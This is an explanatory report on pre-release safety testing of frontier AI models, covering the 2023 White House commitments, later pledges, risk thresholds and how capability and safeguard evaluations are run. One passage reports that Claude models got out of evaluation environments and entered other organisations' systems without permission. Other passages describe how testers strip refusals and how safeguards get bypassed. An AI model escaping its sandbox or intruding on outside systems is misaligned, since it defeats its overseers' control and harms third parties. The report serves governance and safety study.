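# Testing frontier AI products before release: what a promise of safety before going to market requires

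## What the companies promised and which models it covers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available when it is developed. It gains its abilities through training on very large amounts of text and other data, not from programmers writing them in one by one, so the developer has to test the finished model to find out what it can do. Some of these abilities may be dangerous, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers test before release to try to find and address these dangers before the public can use the model.

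In July 2023 no federal law in the United States required companies to test frontier AI models before release. On 21 July the White House announced that seven companies had promised to do so: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, CNAS fellow Tim Fist noted that the seven included most of those with the expertise and supercomputers to build frontier models. In September the White House announced eight more signatories: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Elon Musk's company xAI is not among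 the sixteen.

### The text of the promise

The White House published two different versions of the promise. One is a press fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Under a heading about product safety, the companies promise to have their AI systems security-tested "before their release", partly in-house and partly by independent experts. The fact sheet does not limit which systems this covers.

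The other is the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. It opens with companies' duty to "make sure their products are safe before introducing them to the public". The next sentence explains this duty as a set of activities: testing the safety and capabilities of their systems, submitting them to external testing, assessing biological, cybersecurity and societal risks, and publishing the results. The duty is to reach an outcome, a safe product, which matters when judging whether a company kept its word, because a company could do all of these things and still release something unsafe.

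Eight numbered commitments follow, and two of them carry most of the weight for testing before release. Under commitment 1 the companies promise internal and external red-teaming, which is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model or product fail or do harm. They undertake to develop a detailed red-teaming regime "for all major public releases of new models within scope" and to give significant attention to five areas:

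- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as lowering the barriers to developing or obtaining a weapon
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, with the proviso that these also have defensive uses
- the effects of tool use and of interaction with other systems, including control of physical systems
- the capacity of models to copy themselves
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

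Under Commitment 6, the company is to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. The report should cover the safety evaluations the company ran, limitations that affect appropriate use, risks to society such as unfair treatment of some groups, and the results of adversarial tests of the model's "fitness for deployment". The company may leave out results on dangerous capabilities where publishing them would be irresponsible. Developers now usually call such a report a system card.

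Commitment 1 ties red-teaming to major releases but does not require companies to finish it before the release. The timing comes from the opening duty, the fact sheet and, indirectly, commitment 6, since testing fitness for deployment has little point after deployment. A company that released first and tested later could cite the wording of commitment 1 as a weak defence, but the other passages would not support it.

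The other six commitments cover sharing information, securing unreleased model weights (the file of numbers that contains a trained model's abilities), rewarding outsiders who find flaws, marking AI-generated audio and images, researching societal risks, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. All eight are to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force. Several US states have since passed laws on transparency and incident reporting, but the text does not specify who decides whether such laws end the promise.

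### What the text leaves open

The document does not define "safe." It lists five risk areas for companies to examine, but no result that would count as a failure in any of them. It describes the testers only as "independent domain experts," so a company can choose them, pay them and decide what they see. It also sets no minimum period of access, so two days would satisfy the wording.

No person or body outside the company has the power to stop a release. The text does not specify who inside the company should have it, which left it to each signatory to decide. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which the company prepared for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, describes a Safety and Security Committee of the board that can delay a release until its safety concerns are resolved. OpenAI announced that committee in May 2024, ten months after it signed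 the commitments.

O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements*, reported for the Associated Press on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Fist wanted a mechanism by which a company could prove that it had done enough, because a company can do something on paper without doing it well enough to reduce a risk. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an analysis of a 2026 pledge, raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could act against companies that fail to keep public promises. If so, it should be able to do the same for the 2023 commitments. But the agency would first have to establish what the company had promised, and a promise to give a subject "significant attention"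 is vague enough to be hard to break.

This vagueness is defensible. Nobody in 2023 had a method that could have supported a numerical safety level across all five risk areas, and the full text correctly describes the evaluation of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry". The White House also presented the commitments as a first step towards binding rules, and the vagueness would have mattered less if those rules had come soon after.

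### Models, products and three kinds of test

The opening duty covers products, but the commitments mostly cover models. A product is a model plus the interface, tools, filters and monitoring around it. The same model can be used in a chatbot for schoolchildren, a coding assistant and an agent that books flights, and the risks differ for each.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best. Suppose a developer suspects that its new model could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen. The testers remove or bypass the model's refusals, give it useful tools, try many prompts and let it attempt each task repeatedly. This effort is called elicitation, and without it the test would underestimate the danger. If the model still cannot help, the developer has some reason to worry less.

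If the model can help someone cause harm, the developer adds safeguards to make that harm less likely: training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, and limiting who gets access. A safeguard test then measures whether these hold when someone tries to get past them, so the refusals and filters stay on. Testers can use red-teaming to test either capabilities or safeguards. The White House used the term broadly enough in commitment 1 to cover both, so a company that reports "red-teaming" has not yet specified which kind of test it ran.

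OpenAI's scorecard rated each category of risk before and after safeguards. The company's policy at the time allowed it to deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and to continue developing only those that scored "high" or lower. So a model that scored above "medium" before safeguards could still be deployed if they lowered its score enough. The risk that remains after safeguards is the residual risk, and readers need both scores to know how much a model's rating depends on the safeguards.

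That dependence becomes a serious problem when a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Paul Scharre of CNAS noted that after Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, an uncensored version of one variant was online within a day. He called the treatment of released weights "a gaping hole" in the commitments. The companies had agreed only that a developer should intend the release and consider the security risks first. A good safeguard test result therefore says little about the risk of such a model, which is better judged by its capability evaluation.

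### Which models are in scope

Under a scope clause that precedes the eight commitments, any commitment that mentions particular models applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier were models already released at the time: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Commitments 1 and 6 both use the words "within scope", so the clause applies to both. Within days, Fist concluded that the clause excluded models no more capable than GPT-4 and, it seemed to him, systems for narrow purposes.

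The word "current" is ambiguous. It can mean the frontier of July 2023, fixed by the list of named models, in which case any model more powerful overall than those is permanently in scope. It can also mean the frontier on the day of each release, which moves whenever a more powerful model comes out. The two readings gave the same answer in July 2023, but they now give very different ones because models have become much more powerful in three years, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) observes. Most new general-purpose models from a leading developer are probably in scope under the first reading, while the second covers a model only if it is more powerful than everything anyone has already released.

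A chatbot with 100 million users might run on a model that ranks just behind a rival's best. That model is in scope if the frontier is the 2023 list, but not if the frontier moves as models improve. The number of users makes no difference on either reading, because the clause depends only on the model's power. If the frontier moves, the company could release the model to all 100 million users without any red-teaming and break neither commitment 1 nor commitment 6.

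Both commitments apply to *new* models, commitment 1 to "major" releases and commitment 6 to "significant" ones, and in practice the company decides whether an update to a released model qualifies. If it does, and the frontier is the 2023 list, the update is covered as long as the updated model is more powerful than GPT-4 and the other models on that list. If the frontier moves as new models are released, the updated model has to be more powerful than every released model, including its own predecessor, so a retraining that made the model behave worse without changing its power would not be covered.

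If the company gives an old model control of a web browser and sells the result as an agent, the risks may change a great deal. The companies acknowledged this when they included tool use among the five areas. On a strict reading, the product is still out of scope wherever the frontier lies, because it involves no new model. A more generous reading could cover it, since commitment 1 begins with red-teaming of "models or systems" and the opening duty is about products. OpenAI's practice was closer to the generous reading. Among the system cards it had published since signing, OpenAI included one for Operator, its browser-using agent, and one for the vision capabilities of GPT-4, a model on the 2023 list.

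A model that the company uses only for its own work falls outside commitments 1 and 6 on both readings, because those commitments depend on a public release. Commitment 3 still applies because it covers unreleased weights, but it protects them against theft and leaks and does not address what the model might do inside the company. With a moving frontier, a model also drops out of scope if a rival overtakes it while it is in internal use, and the company can later sell it without the tests that an earlier release would have required.

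The list of named models favours the fixed frontier, as does the word "currently" in a document that took effect at once. The "e.g." before the list favours the moving one, since it makes the names mere examples. The fixed reading seems better for judging whether a company kept its promise, because only that reading extends the duty to make products safe to most of the products people use. Its drawback is that, over the years, it also comes to cover small, cheap models that have passed GPT-4 but are nowhere near the frontier of the day. Neither reading settles what "overall more powerful" means, since the text gives no measure for it and a model can be better than its rivals at mathematics but worse at everything else.

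### The later pledges

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of promises from sixteen companies. These included all seven of the July 2023 signatories, as well as xAI, Mistral AI of France, Zhipu.ai of China, and Samsung and Naver of South Korea. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text, also available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), restates all eight commitments of 2023 as current best practice. It also widens their scope a little by defining frontier AI as models or systems that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a model that equals the most advanced is now covered, but one just behind it still is not.

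The larger addition is a risk threshold, which each company is to set out in a published safety framework. The threshold is the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. The company is to continue developing and deploying a model only if it assesses that the remaining risk is below that level. In the extreme case, the companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The 2023 text contains no comparable commitment. Each company sets its own threshold, with government input "as appropriate", and judges whether a model has crossed it, but outsiders can now hold the company to the threshold it published.

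The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is a promise of another sort. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four commitments at length:

1. internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models "during training and deployment", in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways
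2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and problems get fixed
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended"
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the reports

| | 2023 commitments | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | White House Accord (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies promise | Red-teaming and a public report for major new models; six further commitments | A safety framework; risk assessment across the life of a model; the 2023 commitments as best practice | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee |
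| Risk threshold | None | Each company sets its own, and holds back a model if it cannot keep the risk below it | None |
| Outside testing | External red-teaming that draws on "independent domain experts" | Companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" | An auditor of the company's choice assesses the controls |
| Publication | A report on each significant new release in scope | The framework and how the company carries it out, except where disclosure would add risk or reveal too much of commercial value | None among the four commitments; reports go to the board committee |
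| Consequences of a breach | None in the text | None in the text | None in the text; the Cato Institute discusses action by the Federal Trade Commission |

The Accord contains no test that a model must pass before sale. Its auditor examines whether the company's controls work, not whether a particular model is fit to release. Recent incidents partly explain this focus on controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the wording about hacking with disclosures from three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of evaluation environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had reported similar incidents. These incidents happened during testing, so a check at the point of sale would have come too late to prevent them.

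Even so, much of the vagueness of 2023 is back. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or single method of testing, and the Cato Institute asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust". Government review before release belongs to a separate scheme, also voluntary, under an executive order of June 2026. That September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still urging the president to publish the scheme's framework. The Accord did acquire fixed deadlines, which apply whatever models the companies release in the meantime. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration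 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Companies and governments signed the most recent of these pledges in Paris on 9 November 2026. Under the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers are to disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise mechanisms to shut a model down "during training and internal use", which expressly covers models that are never released. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

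## Deciding how safe is safe enough

None of these pledges contains a figure or a test that separates a safe product from an unsafe one. A developer that means to keep its promise has to set its own standard, and anyone who judges the developer afterwards has to know which standard it chose. The five main ways to set one are to limit the total risk, limit the risk that a release adds, limit how capable a model can be without stronger protection, require certain safeguards, or weigh the risks against the benefits. Developers mix these approaches, often within one document, although the same model can pass under one and fail under another.

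### Five ways to set the level

An absolute limit caps the risk itself, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its severity, added up over every harm that counts. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that 5,000 people die and a one in a million yearly chance that 5 million people die both come to 5 expected deaths a year. Many people would find the second much worse, so an absolute limit may cap the probability of large disasters instead of the expected harm. *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policy with government guidance by the think tank IAPS, refers to a range of yearly probabilities from one in 10,000 down to one in ten billion. IAPS concluded that Anthropic's thresholds at the time probably exceeded that range.

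An absolute limit is attractive because it doesn't change when a rival releases something dangerous, and because the public can compare it with other risks. But applying it requires estimating probabilities, and nobody has good estimates for most of the harms that worry AI developers.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do without it. IAPS cites a tentative Anthropic threshold for one level, which required the risk of misuse to be roughly the same with AI as without it. Researchers can study marginal risk directly by giving one group the model and another group only a search engine, then comparing how the two perform. The result depends heavily on the baseline. If ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous model, each release looks like a small addition, but together they multiply the chance by about 2.6.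 The lower of the two biological thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021, so later chatbots do not raise the baseline.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer says it will apply stronger safeguards or hold the model back. Testers can look for the ability before release without guessing how many people would misuse it. But risk also depends on how good the safeguards are and how many people attempt misuse, so a model can cross a threshold and still pose little risk. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had likely crossed the threshold for helping non-experts make known weapons, yet Anthropic considered the catastrophic risk in this category "very low but not negligible".

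For that reason, developers usually pair a capability threshold with a required standard of safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes this pairing as an "if-then" commitment. If a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company introduces stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. An earlier version of the policy allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if it was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the company had put the corresponding safeguards in place and repeated its assessment. An auditor can check whether a safeguard exists and works as described far more easily than they can check a probability. However, a developer can meet the standard and still leave too much risk, because the people who wrote it could only prepare for attacks they had thought of.

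The last option is to weigh the risks against the benefits, as medicines regulators do when they approve a drug with serious side effects. The clearest case for this approach in AI is cybersecurity, because the same skills help attackers find flaws and defenders repair them, and a cap on risk alone would leave out the benefit to defenders. This approach is also the easiest to distort, because the developer earns money from the release and estimates both the risks and the benefits. The people hurt by an attack may also have gained nothing from the product.

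### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 20 groups a year attempt a biological attack, that 1% of attempts succeed and that each success kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 20 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 200 deaths a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 1.4%, it adds 20 × 0.004 × 1,000 = 80 expected deaths a year.

A developer that allows itself at most 10 added deaths a year cannot release this model unless its safeguards prevent seven-eighths of the added harm. A developer that lets a release raise the existing risk by up to half can release it without safeguards, because the increase is 40%. If the rule is a capability threshold, someone still has to decide whether an increase of 0.4 percentage points counts as meaningful help. Under a safeguard standard, the developer may release the model once the required filters are in place, regardless of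 the estimated risk. If medical research with the same model would save 100 lives a year, a developer that weighs benefits against risks can call the release a net gain of 20 lives a year.

The 1.4-fold rise would be uncertain. One trial with novices produced an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 for the factor by which AI help changes success at laboratory tasks. With a factor of 0.74, the success rate in the example drops to 0.74% and there are 52 fewer deaths a year, as might happen if bad advice led attackers astray. With a factor of 2.62, there are 324 more. The published interval concerns laboratory tasks, not attacks, so its use here is only illustrative, but it shows how little a developer may know when it has to decide. To stay under 10 added deaths a year, the safeguards would have to prevent about 97% of the added harm at the upper end, while no safeguards would be needed at the lower end.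 The number of attempts is also a guess. If there were 200 a year instead of 20, every result would be ten times as large.

### What aviation and nuclear power can measure

Regulators of airliners and nuclear reactors use numerical targets. Aviation regulators set a maximum probability, per hour of flight, of a failure that would destroy the aircraft, and nuclear regulators set a maximum probability, per year of operation, of severe damage to the reactor core. These probabilities are too small to confirm by waiting for accidents. After *n* machine-years without a disaster, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the yearly rate is below about 3/*n*. Confirming a rate of one in 10,000 a year, the lenient end of the range that IAPS cites, would therefore take about 30,000 machine-years without a disaster.

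Engineers get around this by measuring how often each part fails and calculating from the design how the failures combine. If a valve fails once in 1,000 uses and its backup does too, both fail once in a million uses, as long as the failures are independent. Decades of operation then give some check on the calculation, and investigators study accidents and near misses to find what it left out.

AI developers have very little of this. They cannot divide a model into parts with known failure rates, they replace models within months, and they do not know how many people attempt a serious attack. Incident reporting is also patchy. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

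A developer also cannot simply multiply the failure rates of its safeguards. If a model's refusal training and a separate filter each miss 1% of dangerous requests, the two together miss one in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. A cleverly disguised request may get past both, and attackers look for such requests. Sabotage of nuclear plants poses a similar problem, and US regulators specify the kind of attacker that a plant's defences must withstand rather than relying on a probability of sabotage. Numerical targets in AI therefore seem more likely to work for accidental failures than for misuse.

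### Why no single level fits a generative model

An airliner's designers know what it will be used for and the range of weather, weights and speeds it will meet, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use. People write contracts, diagnose rashes and control software with it, and they can type anything, so testers can try only a sample of the possible inputs. The harm also depends on who is asking and where. A list of lethal drug doses helps a nurse avoid a mistake but endangers a suicidal teenager. An average over all users hides these differences, and it is an even worse guide to deliberate misuse. A prompt that defeats the safeguards may turn up only once in 10,000 random tries, but once somebody finds it, it may work almost every time, including for anyone they share it with.

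A rival's release can also change the level of safety a developer requires. Under OpenAI's clause on marginal risk, if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

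There is a good argument for such a clause, since strict safeguards on one model achieve less when an attacker can use another. But if several developers adopt it, the least careful one sets the minimum standard for all of them, and the others can comply with their own rules by staying slightly above it. The real protection is the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

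Developers also disagree with their critics about which harms belong in the calculation. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and handles lesser harms outside its framework. It sets thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 it removed persuasion, which had been one of its four categories, saying it did not fit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning unconvincing. He reported that o3, an OpenAI model, had evaluated the argument and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject of research. He also pointed out that OpenAI's highest risk level for persuasion had described a model able to convince almost anyone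 to act against their interest.

If a risk must be measurable to have a threshold, a grave danger can lack one because it is hard to test for. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research list, which has no comparable thresholds, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information. It expected nuclear risks to be the more severe of the two. By contrast, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh consider crime, unreliable information and failures of critical systems the most pressing concerns today because these already cause harm. They consider catastrophic risks poorly understood, but still want dangerous-capability tests and thresholds in place before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

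### The thresholds in the developers' own words

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and Critical capability "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, similarly distinguish help with known weapons from help with novel ones. The table below takes its wording for CB-1 from *CB Threat Models*. For CB-2, it follows a paraphrase in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents.

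| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to "create known biological or chemical threats" | Critical: the model can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can, with tools and equipment, produce a biological threat without human intervention |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | High: the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating entire attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Critical: the model can find and build working zero-day exploits, mild or severe, "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or can plan and carry out novel attacks when given only a goal |
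| OpenAI, AI self-improvement | High: an effect "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | Critical: "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | CB-1: the model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | CB-2: the model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon |

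A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and also links them to safeguards.

At the High threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. At the Critical threshold, it also requires them during development, and it is to halt further development until it has specified them. Words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "sufficiently" leave much to judgement. OpenAI narrows this a little by presetting scores on automated tests that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders, then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence rather than relying on a score alone.

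A developer can also cross a threshold without any one model doing so. Anthropic has another threshold for AI research, which is met when AI help doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a model and the other the company's research as a whole. But someone who read only the new model's results would have concluded that Anthropic had not yet met the threshold.

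### The European test of acceptable risk

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, comes closest to a legal test of whether a frontier model is safe enough. A provider has to determine that its model's systemic risks are acceptable and explain why. Systemic risks are, roughly, severe, large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause. The Code governs how a provider makes this decision, but the provider chooses its own criteria.

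OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public account of how it complies with the Code and with a California law, describes the process in practice:

1. OpenAI identifies the risks to assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model.
2. It runs tests with preset scores and considers other evidence, such as expert red-teaming, to place the model in one of three tiers for most of these risks.
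3. It assesses the residual risk by the scale and probability of the harm, and adds a safety margin. For example, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.
4. If the residual risk is above the acceptable level, it does not deploy the model without further measures. If the risk is within that level, it records why, including the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold.

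OpenAI also updates its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the decision, such as a serious incident or further training that changes what the model can do. This improves on the 2023 commitments, which let a company release a model without explaining why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. An outsider who has the explanation can check whether the conditions have changed.

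OpenAI gives no figure for the residual risk it would accept. Its account is also close to circular, because a risk above the acceptable level needs measures that "sufficiently minimize" it, and the only sign that the measures are sufficient is that the risk has become acceptable. For cyber attacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the upper two tiers repeat the wording of High and Critical almost exactly, so in these areas OpenAI meets a public requirement largely with thresholds it wrote for itself.

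This framework covers a broader range of harms, though. It includes incidents in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, far below the thousands of deaths in the *Preparedness Framework*. It also includes manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its own thresholds. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and relies mainly on monitoring after release, so listing the risk has not yet produced a firm limit for models.

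### Who sets the levels, and what happens under pressure

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the accounts of possible harm behind the company's thresholds and advises whether safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic also writes and revises its own thresholds, as the Seoul commitments of 2024 allow. A company can therefore move a threshold just as its models approach it, and it will always have a respectable reason, because the early thresholds were rough. OpenAI (2023) called its first thresholds "speculative" and said that it would keep refining them.

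OpenAI's 2025 revision made one risk threshold easier to reach and two harder, which gives the company more room in those two areas. In 2023, a model reached Critical in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". The 2025 wording requires only "many hardened real-world critical systems", so a model reaches the level sooner. In biology, a model that enabled an expert to develop any novel threat used to count as High. Now the threat has to be "highly dangerous", and the level is Critical, so a model that helps with a weaker novel threat may not reach either threshold. The Critical threshold for AI research also rose. One of the original examples was a model that could, on its own, find and confirm a way to train models with half the computing power. Such a model would be far less capable than the superhuman researcher described in the later text.

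OpenAI's actions in 2026 are harder to defend. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it was still rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

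Two weeks later, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, described the safeguards such a model needs, and announced that Astra's were good enough for release. It began the release within two days, as its *Safety overview* (2026) confirms. The threshold did have some effect, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its protections. But OpenAI published the standard together with its decision that Astra met it, so outsiders had no chance to question the standard first.

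Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic has since made smaller edits to the policy. In April it reworded its threshold for AI research and said this did not significantly change the substance. It later reworded CB-2 and called that change a clarification too.

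According to ConductAtlas, CB-2 previously concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and now requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists. If that paraphrase is accurate, "clarification" seems too mild a word for the change. A model could help such a team a great deal without being able to replace the best specialists, so it might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one.

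Commercial pressure certainly exists, but none of this proves that it moved the thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), on 30 November 2026 OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause in training as a reason for common standards. OpenAI proposed industry-wide thresholds, the first of which would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

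Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that would let regulators block a release if they consider its risk unacceptable. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Regulators would face the same uncertainty about the numbers as developers do, but they would not lose sales by being strict.

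### Whether a model can be safe on its own

One objection to all of these levels is that safety may not be a property of a model alone. For example, a script that lists the open connections on a company's network can help an administrator close them or an intruder get in, and the correct answer to either person's request is the same. An attacker can also split a job into requests that look harmless and send them to several companies' models. Whether any real damage follows depends on how well the target has protected itself. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly write that risks arise across tool use, organisational processes and social networks as well as from a model's individual outputs. On this view, a developer that certifies a model as safe cannot know that it is, and society would do better to strengthen the defences around the model.

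The objection has merit, but the developer still has to decide whether to release the model and cannot leave that decision to network defenders around the world. The developer also controls much of the setting in which the model is used. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes different protections for research, internal use and public release. With Astra, the company at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as permission to retrain it, can require a new assessment even though the model is the same.

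A developer can claim that a model adds no more than a stated amount of risk when specified people use it with specified safeguards, rather than claiming that the model is safe. It can hardly make this narrower claim after publishing the weights, because it no longer controls who uses the model or which safeguards are in place.

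## Testing for dangerous capabilities inside the company

After setting a capability threshold, a developer needs to find out whether its new model crosses it. Nobody can measure "meaningful counterfactual assistance" directly, so the developer measures a proxy and draws inferences from it. It describes a route by which the model could lead to harm, chooses tasks that represent steps on that route, and decides which version of the model to test and with which safeguards. It then tries to bring out the model's full ability, runs and scores the tests, and compares the result with the threshold. Most possible mistakes in this process make the model look less dangerous than it is.

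### From a route to harm to a set of tasks

A route to harm, or threat model, consists of a kind of attacker and the steps they have to complete. A novice who wants to make a known biological weapon, for example, has to find reliable instructions, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the product. The developer looks for the steps at which such people usually fail, because help with a step that anyone can manage adds little risk. It also has to consider more than one kind of attacker, because a model whose advice novices cannot carry out may still save a trained virologist months of work.

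Testers cannot let a model cause real harm, so they use written questions, simulated computer networks or harmless laboratory work instead. *ChemDIRT* (2026), a set of chemistry tests, found that a model's performance can change sharply between two equivalent wordings of a question, and cautions against broad claims based on a single task or template. A developer that words each question in only one way may record a failure where a real user would succeed by rephrasing.

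Some tasks are also faulty. A missing file or a wrong answer key lowers the score of every model that attempts the task. If the model saw the answer in training, or can look it up during the test, its score will be too high. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. The guide is for outside testers, but its advice applies equally to a company's own tests.

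### Which version to test, and with which safeguards

A model keeps changing until its release. If a developer tests it in March, trains it further and releases it in June, the tests will have measured a weaker model than the one people use. Testing the final version gives the most accurate results but leaves the least time to act on them. A sensible compromise is to test several versions during development, leave a safety margin for later gains in capability, and repeat the most important tests at the end.

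The developer also has to decide which safeguards to switch off, because a refusal caused by a safeguard can look like inability. Anthropic has run its cybersecurity evaluations without the filters around the model but with the model's safety training in place. It sometimes also uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training.

The chemistry benchmark *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) gives two scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The first counts refusals as wrong answers, and the second uses answers from a different Anthropic model, Opus 5, for the questions Fable 5 refused. The great majority of the refusals were on questions about biologics, which are medicines made with living cells. Someone who saw only the first score could conclude that Fable 5 was weak in biology, when it had mostly declined to answer. The second score does not show how able Fable 5 is either, because some of the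 answers come from Opus 5.

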